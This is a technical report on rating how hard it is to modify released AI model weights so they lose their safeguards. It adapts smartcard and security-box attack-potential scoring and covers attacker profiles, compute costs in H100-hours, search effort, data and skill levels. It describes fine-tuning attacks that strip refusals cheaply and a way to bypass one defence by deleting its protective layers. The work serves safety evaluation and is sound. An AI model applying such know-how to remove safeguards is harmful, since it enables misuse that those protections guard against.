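The evaluator calculates the score twice, once from the effort actually spent plus the points for the open sample, and once from an estimate of what an attacker without the sample would need. The lower total counts. Suppose an evaluator takes three weeks with a sensitive sample, and an attacker without it would need six weeks, with all other factors equal. The first calculation gives 3 points for time and 5 for the sample, or 8 together. The second gives 5 points for time alone, so the evaluator uses the second. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for more analysis if they aren't.

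As an exception, the evaluator rates the whole attack as not practical if it isn't practical without the samples, the samples aren't public, and the developer formally states that customers' devices lack the function the evaluators used. ENISA warns that a careless estimate for the attacker without samples could otherwise cause a good product to fail.

The developer must also check for what ENISA calls a sibling product, one already on sale that shares the relevant features but has fewer protections, because an attacker could practise on it instead. If anyone can buy the sibling but it isn't publicly known that it works as a substitute, the evaluator gives 2 points, as for a restricted sample.

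### Payment terminals and other security boxes

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) gives a second EU table for devices that keep their secrets inside a protective case, such as payment terminals, the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours, and the modules that store encryption keys for banks. This table restores the window of opportunity as a factor, because an attacker who needs long access to such a device may be caught. An expert gets 2 points in identification and 3 in exploitation, compared with 5 and 4 for smartcards.

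The points for samples depend on the kind of device. A non-functional device, which lacks its final firmware but is useful for studying the mechanics, gets 1 point in each phase. A functional device, which has the firmware but is not ready for real use, gets 2, and one that works in its real setting gets 4. The evaluator multiplies these points by 1.5 if the attack needs two devices of the same kind, by 2 for three or four, and by up to 5 for more than ten. If different combinations of devices would work, the evaluator uses the one with the lowest total. For example, two non-functional and two functional devices would score 4.5 points, but four functional ones can do the same job and score 4.

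*JILL "Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes"* (2022), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that this factor let a product with weak hardware protection claim 8 points just because the attacker needed a fully functional sample. ANSSI considered this unjustified and changed its table. The EU's Version 2 revised the same factor in February 2025 in light of experience with evaluations.

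Evaluators measure time by the labour spent, counting 8 hours to a day, 40 to a week and 180 to a month. They divide the duration of an unattended step by three, since a computer, unlike a person, can work around the clock. A computation that runs unattended for 72 hours therefore counts as 24 hours, or three working days.

Yuan (2025), in *Assessing Security Levels & Functional Interoperability*, suggests using this table for the electronic control units in cars, which he sees as similarly exposed to attack. In his example, an attacker targets a firmware update. The device returns different error messages for different faulty files, which suggests that its signature check may be vulnerable to disturbance. The attacker disturbs the power supply at the right moment, and the device accepts forged firmware.

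| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 2 |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 2 |
| Samples | 2 | 4 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

The total of 28 means that the device resists Moderate attackers. It includes 2 points for expertise in exploitation, but ENISA's table doesn't have that value. A proficient attacker gets 1 and an expert 3, so the total should be 27 or 29. Either total gives the same result. Yuan then rates a version with less time in identification and a layman in exploitation at 21, but his own entries add up to 24, the highest whole number below Moderate. Errors of this size are easy to make and can change the result near a threshold.

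### One attack that scores 13 or 20

PSA Certified, a scheme for the chips in connected devices, uses the smartcard points but drops the open-samples factor. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) assumes that attackers can get chips that have no secrets installed yet, though a vendor that ships only locked devices may be able to argue for extra points. A product must resist every attack worth up to 15 points at Level 2, 20 at Level 3 and 24 at Level 4. On the smartcard scale, these levels correspond to resisting Basic, Enhanced-Basic and Moderate attackers.

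The evaluation runs for a fixed time, an approach that also has its own European standard, EN 17640. If the attack with the lowest score would take too long to test, the laboratory may use a quicker attack that needs more skill or better equipment as a proxy for it. The laboratory then extrapolates the score of the full attack from partial tests.

GlobalPlatform rates one attack under two assumptions. In this attack, an expert with specialised equipment takes up to a month to find a way to disturb the chip so that it accepts unsigned software. Identification scores 11 points, with 3 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment.

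If the attack reveals a secret that every device of that type shares, the expert can build a software image that loads on any of them. A layman can then carry out the rest of the attack in under an hour with standard equipment, which scores 2 points. The total is 13, so the chip fails even Level 2.

If the devices share no secret, each new attacker has to disturb each target device again. This takes up to a day (3 points), proficient skill (2) and specialised equipment (4). With the points for the first attacker's work, the total is 20, and the chip can still pass Level 2. The first attacker does the same work in both cases, so the 7-point difference comes entirely from repeating the attack. A modified AI model that somebody has uploaded is more like the chip with the shared secret.

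GlobalPlatform also tells evaluators to score the whole attack path, factor by factor, rather than add up the totals of the separate techniques an attacker combines. Two techniques that take two days each still fit within a week, and the attacker may need the same skill and equipment for both.

### Where the smartcard table fits badly

Evaluators have few other established methods, so they apply the smartcard table to products it wasn't designed for. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists several ways connected devices differ from smartcards. Smartcards often share keys, so the loss of one can compromise a whole class of cards, while many modern devices have unique keys. Smartcard evaluators concentrate on physical attacks, but remote attacks are a greater threat to the owner of a connected device, and the number of samples hardly matters for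 those. Vendors also patch connected devices regularly, whereas smartcards are often hard to update.

The table is also poorly suited to attacks that chain several flaws. O'Donoghue describes a takeover of the protected area in a phone chip that used four vulnerabilities, and rates each at 6 to 8 points for identification. If one expert finds all four with the same equipment, only the time needed increases, and time is capped at 6 points for identification. An attack with four difficult steps may therefore score only a few points more than an attack with one.

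### How the groups build and revise a table

Groups of industry experts write these tables. The smartcard group, JHAS, grew out of ISCI, and a sister group called JEDS covers security boxes. Both belong to SOG-IS, a body of European government agencies. For the EU scheme, a group of national authorities endorses each text, and the European Commission then makes it binding. GlobalPlatform's new group, which O'Donoghue chairs, is open to any member organisation. Each member may send up to two experts, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

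The groups also keep catalogues of attacks. ENISA's catalogue ranges from physical probing to software attacks, and laboratories must consider every attack in it but don't have to carry them all out. The public text only outlines the attacks. Certification bodies hold the detailed descriptions and can supply reference ratings. The new GlobalPlatform group plans a catalogue of hardware and software attacks, with a rating method suited to software.

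Trial ratings link the catalogue to the points. Merle reports extensive work on examples, both to check that standard attacks got sensible scores and to give evaluators something to compare new attacks with. These trials may be the only real test of the point values, since people who know the attacks can tell when an easy one scores higher than a hard one.

Revisions followed, often after a problem in practice. A December 2007 edition made it explicit that evaluators must add the points from the two phases. In each evaluation, the laboratory must justify its points, and the developer can challenge them. If they can't agree, the certification body decides.

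### Earlier scores for attacks on AI

Methods for scoring attacks on machine learning have had far less of this testing. RMF tested its effort measure for backdoors on only two attacks. The measure also leaves out skill and data, which an inability claim may depend on.

FRAME's list of what an attacker must already have, such as knowledge of the model, helps to distinguish attacks on a hosted system. Everyone who downloads a released model's weights has complete access to them, so knowledge of the model does very little to distinguish attacks on it.

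AI also changes the effort ordinary attacks take. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic under the time needed to find a vulnerability, but doesn't propose how to score them. The time an agent spends searching for flaws overnight could count as unattended time, which the security-box table divides by three. The evaluator would still have to decide whether the agent's skill counts as the attacker's expertise or as equipment, which have different points.

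## Stating the outcome and the attacker that a claim covers

Before a rater assigns points, somebody has to decide which modifications count as successful and which attackers the model is supposed to resist. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor's security target sets the strength of the attacker. Developers who release model weights rarely publish anything as definite, so the rater may have to write this part of the claim or press the developer for it.

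### What counts as a successful modification

Describing a successful outcome starts with identifying the harm. For a safeguard-removal claim, a published list of harmful requests may be enough. An inability claim also has to specify how serious the harm is. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets one threshold at weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model could be well below that threshold and still help somebody poison a building.

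The rater then needs a test. Zhang describes three kinds: automated question sets, experts who try to get dangerous help out of the model, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Only question sets are practical to run on every modified copy that a tester produces, but they are the least like real misuse, which involves a lot of back and forth with the model. One such set, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written by virologists with PhDs. A rater might use a question set to find the successful attack that takes the least effort, then ask experts to examine the resulting model.

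No standard procedure exists for testing modified models. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of malicious fine-tuning before release.

The claim should also specify what the model may look up. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats because its developers had filtered the training data. It still answered questions on the subject well when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Anyone can supply such a document without modifying the weights, so a claim about what the model can answer from memory covers less than many readers will assume. Casper and colleagues add that nobody seems to have directly tested whether such a model is worse at finding the right document on its own.

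The pass mark depends on how many attempts the model gets. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better reflect the time and money an attacker has. Suppose a model solves a task in 3% of attempts. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.97^{5} \approx 14\% \quad \text{in five attempts, and} \quad 1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\% \quad \text{in a hundred.}$$

Someone who runs the model on their own computer can easily make many attempts. But a hundred attempts help only an attacker who can recognise the correct answer, so the number of attempts should match the knowledge the claim assumes the attacker has.

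Some modifications remove a model's refusals but leave it barely able to write a paragraph. A claim can exclude them by limiting how far the modified model may fall below the released one on a test of general ability. The comparison has to be with the released model because defences can also reduce ability. Casper and colleagues report that defences which survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. If testers compared the modified model with an undefended version instead, a damaging defence could push the model past the limit before anyone attacked it, and no attack would count as successful.

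A strict limit on how much ability the modified model may lose favours the developer, because an attacker can keep an unmodified copy for ordinary work and use the damaged one only for requests that the original refuses. The limit should therefore probably be loose if the harm depends on a few answers, and stricter if one model has to plan and carry out a long task, such as a cyberattack.

### The baseline

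A model is dangerous to the extent that it helps an attacker do more than they could without it, so the result also depends on what the attacker is assumed to have already. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. The gap would probably have been smaller if the comparison group could have used an older open-weight model.

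Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested its practical knowledge of risky biology. According to Zhang, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and two other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. A developer can argue that the release changes little by comparing the model with those two, but would find it harder to argue this by comparing it with a search engine. OpenAI concluded in its study that the release could add new biological risk.

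A baseline of other open-weight models also rises with each release, so a series of developers could each truthfully claim to have added little risk while the total risk grows a lot. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons. That threshold depends on whether a team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, where "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is stricter, but it becomes less realistic as better models spread.

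### How one decision changes the score

Suppose a developer claims that a model can't give serious help with a type of chemical weapon. The test consists of questions about problems in laboratory chemistry. The model may consult a laboratory manual and gets five attempts at each question. Novices with a search engine score 35%, the best other open-weight model scores 50% and human experts score 60%.

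The testers try four attacks and score them with the general Common Criteria table. They add no points for knowledge or access because the weights are public.

| Attack | Points | Chemistry score | General ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layman downloads the model and gives it the manual | 0 | 41% | None |
| A proficient person fine-tunes it for a week on public textbooks | 3 + 1 = 4 | 46% | 1 point |
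| An expert trains it for five weeks on a specialist dataset, with specialised equipment | 6 + 7 + 4 = 17 | 57% | 8 points |
| A chemist and a machine-learning engineer, both experts, spend five months on it with specialised equipment | 8 + 15 + 4 = 27 | 64% | 2 points |

The cheapest successful path, and with it the rating, depends on the definition of success.

| A modification succeeds if the model scores | General ability it may lose | Cheapest successful attack | Band |
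|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, five points above novices with a search engine | 10 points | 0 points | Basic |
| 55%, five points above the best other open-weight model | 10 points | 17 points | Moderate |
| 55%, as above | 5 points | 27 points | Beyond High |
| 60%, the level of human experts | 10 points | 27 points | Beyond High |

The model and the attacks are the same in every row. The model fails every level of vulnerability assessment when it is compared with the search engine, because an attacker only has to download it, but it passes every level when it is compared with human experts. Reducing the allowed loss of general ability from 10 points to 5 excludes the expert's attack and raises the score by 10 points. Two laboratories can therefore test the same model correctly and report opposite results.

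### Which developers name an attacker

On 21 April 2026, Zhang surveyed the twelve developers of advanced models that had published safety policies. He recorded how each policy described attackers in two areas: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Attackers who seek such weapons | Attackers in cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | Moderately skilled, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding |
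| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; moderately resourced teams with expert backing | None |
| Cohere | None | None |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology; "a determined actor" | "A determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1m of compute |
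| Meta | Actors of low, moderate and high skill; a group with "extensive resources" | Only a comparison with a month or more of work by expert teams |
| Microsoft | People with a STEM education; experts with a PhD | From low-skilled to "well-resourced and expert" |
| NAVER | None | None |
| Nvidia | None | None |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts | "Unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
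| xAI | At most the word "terrorists" | None |

Eight of the twelve describe an attacker in at least one area, but most of them use terms that a tester can't apply. "Well-resourced" could mean a criminal gang with $100,000 or an intelligence agency. Only Magic gives a level of education, a time limit and a budget, describing an undergraduate with three months and $1m. A tester could hire such a person, or at least stop an experiment when it reaches either limit. But Magic doesn't specify what data the undergraduate has or how many people help.

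The survey used Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, is more specific about the attacker. Its threshold for new weapons refers to a "well-resourced team", and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The example gives the attacker's money and skill, but not the time available. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic still refers to "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" without giving a figure.

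For OpenAI, Zhang used the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements and described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still applied it in September, in *Path to Astra*, and no new version appears to have come out by early October. The other ten developers may also have changed their wording since April.

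Most developers that describe attackers in detail keep their best models on their own servers. Zhang points out that large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about the attackers they expect.

### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang's solution is to use the same six attributes for every attacker. The proposal comes from a master's capstone paper at Tsinghua University and is based on a review of earlier work. Zhang checked it against a published list of conditions for a good taxonomy, but doesn't report any trial in which evaluators used it.

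| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts; runs their own copy of a model; builds tools around models; changes the weights; makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; can work and solve problems alone; complete mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Up to 4 people; about 4 to 12; 12 to 30 with defined roles; 30 to 100 under central command; 100 or more |
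| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available; restricted access, such as a university laboratory; self-controlled; large-scale facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; $1,000 to $50,000; $50,000 to $1m; $1m to $10m; over $10m |
| Time horizon | Under a day; a day to a week; a week to a month; one to six months; over six months |

The money tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money, while the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000. These figures cover whole operations, and modifying a model may cost far less. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, which is within the budget of the lowest tier.

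The time tiers come from records of terrorist planning and reports on how long hackers go undetected in a network. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources cover different phases of an attack. His time horizon also includes all the preparation for the harm, such as buying equipment or finding a laboratory, so an attacker with a six-month horizon might have only a few weeks to work on the model.

Zhang describes two example attackers. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months with a university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a criminal group of five with a budget of $50,000 to $1m and at most a week. They need different tests, even though a policy might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the biology and would mainly use a model for planning, whereas the criminals would use it to fill gaps in their knowledge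 of the target.

Neither example reaches the tier of technical sophistication at which an attacker changes weights. That tier covers everything from running an ordinary fine-tuning job to training a model from scratch, so it barely distinguishes between attackers who modify models. For released models, the scale needs finer steps around fine-tuning, where these attackers differ most.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a simpler scale in 2024, in a report on protecting model weights from theft. It has five levels of operational capacity, which Zhang summarises:

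1. amateur attempts
2. opportunistic efforts by professionals
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading institutions with cyber capabilities
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions

At level 2, for example, one person proficient in information security has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

RAND's levels are convenient because they give each attacker a single rank, and Google DeepMind already uses them to describe who might steal its models. But that rank combines skill, money, time and headcount, and the skill it describes is breaking into computer systems, which attackers don't need when anyone can download the model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes models in the evenings would be at level 1 as a hacker but could be more dangerous to an open-weight model than a syndicate at level 3.

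### What an attacker has and what an attack needs

One way to use an attacker profile, such as Zhang's or RAND's, is to compare it directly with what an attack needs. Let $h_i$ be the attacker's level on attribute $i$, and $n_i(a)$ the level that attack $a$ needs. The attacker can carry out the attack if

$$n_i(a) \le h_i \quad \text{for every attribute } i.$$

In an attack potential rating, by contrast, a surplus in one factor can make up for a shortage in another.

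Magic's undergraduate is the most precisely described attacker in the survey, but even this attacker can't be converted into points without a scale for compute. On the general table, a proficient attacker gets 3 points and three months adds 10. The table has no row for money. If $1m of compute counts as specialised equipment, it adds 4 points and the total is 17, in the Moderate band. If it counts as bespoke, it adds 7 and the total is 20, in the High band. The model would have to withstand every attack worth up to 19 points in the first case and up to 24 in the second.

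Suppose the limit is 19 points. The model then fails if an expert with standard equipment can attack it successfully in a week (7 points) or if a layman can do so in a year (19 points), although the undergraduate has neither the expert's skill nor the layman's time. Under the direct comparison, neither attack would count against a claim about this undergraduate.

For released weights, a claim that isn't limited to one type of attacker is usually more useful, though a developer might object that rating the model by points tests a stronger claim than the developer made. If an expert removes the safeguards in a week and uploads the result, an undergraduate can download it the same day, and a claim that covered only undergraduates is no longer true.

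Zhang's tiers are too wide to convert into points. A time horizon of one to six months covers 7 to 17 points. A budget in the $50,000 to $1m tier buys roughly one to 25 high-end GPUs at Zhang's price of about $40,000 each. A claim should therefore give specific figures for time and money as well as the tier.

### A complete claim

A claim that includes all these decisions can follow a template:

> When [people, skill and subject knowledge] modify [model and version] with [data, equipment and money] in [time], the modified model does not reach [threshold] on [test of a stated harm], given [attempts and documents], while losing no more than [amount] on [test of general ability]. The threshold is based on [baseline and date]. The model resists every attack rated at [points] or less.

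For the invented model, the developer might write:

> The attacker is one computer science graduate without chemistry training, who has three months, public data and $50,000 of rented compute. When this attacker modifies Model M, version 1.0, the model does not reach 55% on the chemistry test without losing more than 10 points on a test of general knowledge. On the chemistry test, the model gets five attempts per question and a laboratory manual. The 55% threshold is five points above the score of the best other open-weight model on 1 October 2026. The model resists every attack rated up to 19 points on the attack potential scheme.

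The graduate's total is 17 points, with 3 for skill, 10 for time and 4 for equipment, if $50,000 of compute counts as specialised. The claim's limit is 19 because that total is in the Moderate band, which ends at 19. But the expert's five-week attack also scores 17, and it reached 57% with a loss of 8 points. The last sentence of the claim is therefore false, even if no graduate could do the same. The developer could lower the limit to 13, the top of the Enhanced-Basic band, since none of the attacks with lower totals reached 55%.

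The developer could also reduce the allowed loss of general ability to 5 points, which would exclude the expert's attack and make the original limit of 19 hold. A reader who saw only the final claim wouldn't know that the developer had changed the definition of success after seeing the results. Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering their plans before a trial. Zhang similarly proposes a public registry that records each attacker profile before the test results are known. The same entry should also include the harm, the test, the threshold, the allowed loss and the baseline, because changing any of them can change the rating as much as changing the attacker.

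## Choosing factors and levels for modifying model weights

The meaning of a claim that a model resists every attack worth up to 19 points depends on how attacks are scored. The general Common Criteria table was designed for products such as firewalls and operating systems. It still helps to apply the table unchanged to a released model first, because the results show which parts need to change.

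### What the original table leaves to score

Two of the five factors add little to the rating. Window of opportunity scores 0 because a modifier has their own copy of the model, can make more without limit, and works where the developer can't see them. Knowledge of the product usually scores 0 because the weights and the model's structure are public. It scores higher when an attack requires a training detail that the developer has kept private, such as a list of the documents it filtered out. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't publish even the amount of data they filtered.

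Time, expertise and equipment remain. Expertise can add at most 8 points and equipment at most 9, so the time an attack takes sets a ceiling on its score:

$$s_{\max} = \text{points for time} + 8 + 9.$$

| Attack finished within | Points for time | Highest possible total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 | 17 | Moderate |
| Two weeks | 2 | 19 | Moderate |
| One month | 4 | 21 | High |
| Two months | 7 | 24 | High |
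| Three months | 10 | 27 | Beyond High |

An attack that succeeds within two weeks can't score above Moderate, however much compute it uses, so a model vulnerable to it fails AVA_VAN.4. An attack that succeeds within two months can't reach Beyond High, so a model vulnerable to it fails AVA_VAN.5.

Even these ceilings are generous, because the 9 points for equipment require different types of bespoke equipment for different steps, and a large group of GPUs is only one type. Suppose two experts from different fields use 10,000 GPUs for two weeks, or 3.36 million GPU-hours. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, rented for about $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the attack costs more than $9m. It scores 2 points for time, 8 for expertise and 7 for equipment, a total of 17. A single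 expert who works for two months with specialised equipment also scores 17.

The same attack can also score lower if the attacker rents more GPUs for less time. Eight GPUs running for 30 days and 240 GPUs running for one day both use 5,760 GPU-hours and cost about $15,800 to rent. If the evaluator treats both as specialised equipment, as Common Criteria does for hundreds of linked PCs, the slower option gets 4 points for equipment and 4 for time, while the faster one gets only the 4 for equipment. The evaluator records the lower-scoring option, so the month of computing adds nothing to the score.

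### Compute

Setting levels for compute requires a unit. Casper and colleagues list several measures that researchers use for modification attacks, including training steps, tokens (words or word fragments), compute and effort. Steps are hard to compare because one step may process a single example or several hundred. Tokens are better, but *A Few Steps Further* warns that its token counts measure how much training the model received and don't estimate total compute.

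A rater can convert tokens into operations. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the calculation that adjusts the weights takes about four more. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token,

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

One attack in *A Few Steps Further* runs for 3,375 steps. If we assume, for illustration, a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 examples of 500 tokens in each step, the attack processes 27 million tokens and needs about $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. An H100 can do at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the attack takes about 72 minutes and costs $3.30.

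At that working rate, one H100-hour is about $10^{18}$ operations, so raters can convert results from other chips. The H100-hour is probably the most practical unit because it is easy to record and readers can price it.

Some defences also add little to the attacker's costs. According to Casper and colleagues, research on defences often reports that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but independent testers found that the best defences resist several hundred steps. Under the same assumptions, 500 steps cost about 50 cents, so a defence that raised the requirement from 500 steps to 3,375 would add less than $3.

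The size of the machine needs no points of its own, because a modifier can rent several GPUs by the hour. *RMF* defines an attacker's computational resources as the minimum hardware needed to develop and carry out the attack. A model with 120 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 240 GB, three times the memory of an H100.

Papers on attacks and defences seldom give enough information to choose a level for this factor. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against an attacker with a single 80 GB GPU and about 100 harmful examples. This description is unusually specific, but it omits how long the attacker may use the GPU. With so few examples, the attacker would probably need less than an hour.

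The price of an H100-hour depends on how the attacker buys it. EconoTimes gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 across 36 listings, alongside the $2.74 that renters paid at smaller cloud companies. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, one of these companies, raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October. One-year contracts cost less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts them at $2.35 in March, up from $1.70 in October 2025.

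| Price of an H100 in 2026 | Per hour | Hours that $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March | $2.35 | 426 |
| Actual rentals, mid-October | $2.74 | 365 |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October | $3.53 | 283 |
| Nebius on demand, from 1 October | $4.50 | 222 |

Prices also change too fast to serve as boundaries between levels. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that since January 2026 rental prices have risen by 35% for the H100 and by 160% for the newer H200. An attack that used $10,000 of H200 time in January would cost $26,000 after that rise. If a boundary were set at $20,000, the model's rating would improve although neither the model nor the attack had changed.

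The boundaries should therefore be in hours, with the cost and its date beside them. Raters can take the price from a public source such as S&P Global Energy, which publishes daily US prices for the H100 and three newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that combines prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with surveys of contracts.

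| H100-hours needed | Cost at $2.74 to $4.50 an hour | Reason for the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Up to $27–45 | One GPU running overnight. Most people could pay this without planning for it. |
| Up to 720 | Up to $2,000–3,200 | One GPU running for a month |
| Up to 5,760 | Up to $16,000–26,000 | One eight-GPU server running for a month. A larger job needs several servers working together, which takes more engineering. |
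| Up to 57,600 | Up to $158,000–259,000 | Ten such servers running for a month |
| More | More | The attacker could train a small model from scratch instead. |

The last boundary is based on Huang and colleagues' point that protecting a released model matters less against an attacker with much greater resources, who could train a separate harmful model. By the formula above, 57,600 H100-hours are enough to train a model with 5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Such a model would be far weaker than the best released ones, so the boundary is cautious. GPU supply is another reason to put the boundary there. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity for every type of GPU was sold out in early 2026, so a large job may need a contract as well as money.

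### Search effort

Attackers rarely succeed with the first settings they try, such as how much each step changes the weights and how many steps to run. Search effort is the number of complete attempts, including failures, that an attacker would need without already knowing which settings work.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing resistance to modification, is a convenient reference. For each pairing of a model and an attack, the toolkit automatically tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. With nine types of attack, a full test of one model takes 360 runs.

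| Runs needed | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 | A published recipe works unchanged. |
| 2 to 40 | A known attack works after one automatic search for good settings. |
| 41 to 360 | The attacker has to search through several known attacks. |
| More than 360 | Known attacks have probably failed, so the attacker needs a new one. |

A tester's own count can overstate the effort, because a cautious laboratory may carry on after its first success. If $k$ of $n$ combinations succeed, an attacker who tries them in random order needs on average

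$$\frac{n+1}{k+1}$$

runs to reach the first success. With 4 successes in 40 runs, that is 8.2 runs. This is only a rough guide, since an automatic search learns from its earlier runs and doesn't choose settings at random.

Searching is cheap on small models. In the 8-billion-parameter example, each run takes 1.2 H100-hours, so all 360 runs take 432 H100-hours and cost about $1,200. The same search on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800 H100-hours and costs over $10,000.

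Attackers also need compute to check whether each attempt worked. *A Few Steps Further* tested each of its 96 attacked models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 600 general questions at 21 points during training, or 33,600 answers per attack. Researchers need that many to plot how a defence weakens. An attacker who wants one working model needs far fewer, and a rater should count only the answers that attacker needs.

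### Data

More compute doesn't necessarily make up for missing data. *Fool's Gold* (2026) tests a defence that leaves wrong values in the model's answers about hazardous subjects, so that anyone who removes the refusals gets bad instructions. The researchers removed the refusals from a defended 14-billion-parameter model, then tried to repair its answers by training it on correct but harmless examples, for 300 steps and for 3,000.

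The share of answers with a fatal error fell as training went on, but the share of correct details didn't recover, because the model had replaced wrong values with omissions and vague statements. Taking the most common of several answers didn't help, because the answers didn't contain the right values. Accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols fell from 41.0% to 34.6% after 300 steps and was only 35.9% after 3,000.

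This evidence is limited. The researchers tried one model and one light fine-tuning method, which damaged even the undefended model. That model could reconstruct 18 of 24 items before the training and 7 afterwards. A stronger method might do better. Still, ten times as many steps on the wrong data brought back almost nothing, which is a good reason to score data separately from compute. Casper and colleagues, however, say it is unclear how far the need for training data can hold attackers back.

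Quantity, quality and access all affect how hard data is to get. Quantity is the easiest to measure, but it mostly affects how long the work takes. If a specialist needs ten minutes to write an example, 2,000 examples take 333 hours, or a little over eight weeks of full-time work. It therefore makes sense to count quantity under time and base the data levels on whichever part of the data is hardest to obtain.

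| Data the attack needs | Reason for the boundary |
|---|---|
| A ready-made public dataset, or about 100 simple examples | Anyone can download the dataset. At five minutes each, 100 examples take about a day to write. |
| Public material that somebody has to find, select and turn into examples | The content is free, but a person has to recognise what is relevant. |
| Examples that a trained specialist has to write or correct | The attacker can't judge the quality without help. |
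| Data that its owner shares only with vetted users, or that only a practitioner can write | Money alone may not be enough, and asking for the data leaves a trace. |
| Unpublished data that a few institutions hold | The attacker needs an insider or a theft. |

The public dataset in *A Few Steps Further* has 9,000 training examples but still belongs at the lowest level, as do the 100 examples that Huang and colleagues assume. Most attacks on refusals will also be at that level. An attack on an inability claim could be at any of the five levels.

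The test has to cover the quality of the data, because a large dataset full of errors may be no better than the harmless examples in *Fool's Gold*. A rater could have a specialist check 50 random examples and publish the share that were correct. If another released model can write correct examples, the data counts as public, since anyone can generate it.

### Machine-learning skill and subject knowledge

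One way to add the finer steps that Zhang's scale for technical sophistication lacks is to ask what the attacker had to change.

| Machine-learning skill | What the attacker changes | Reason for the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing. They use a finished tool or a model that somebody else has modified. | They only follow a download page. |
| Recipe user | The data and settings of a published program | They can run a training job and tell whether it worked. |
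| Adapter | The program itself or the structure of the model | They can find out why a recipe fails and repair it. |
| Inventor | The method. No published method works. | They do what would count as new research. |

The boundary between a recipe user and an adapter matches ENISA's smartcard boundary between a proficient attacker and an expert. Raters should assume that the attacker has all tools publicly available on the rating date, including AI coding assistants, because otherwise the score would apply only to attackers who don't use them.

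The defence in *Gradient Immunity* shows why the step from recipe user to adapter matters. Huang and colleagues insert a layer into the model that blocks learning from harmful examples, and a second part that cancels the layer's effect on the model's answers. They exclude attackers who remove or bypass the protected parts, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They also assume that the developer protects those parts, for example by encrypting them. If all the weights were public and unprotected, an attacker who could edit the model's code might delete both parts and recover the original model. A rater would have to include this attack, which would take an adapter's skill but hardly any compute.

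Subject knowledge is knowledge of the field the harm involves, such as chemistry. It counts only if the attacker needs it to modify the model, for instance to write examples or check answers. What they need afterwards to carry out the harm belongs in the claim's description of the attacker.

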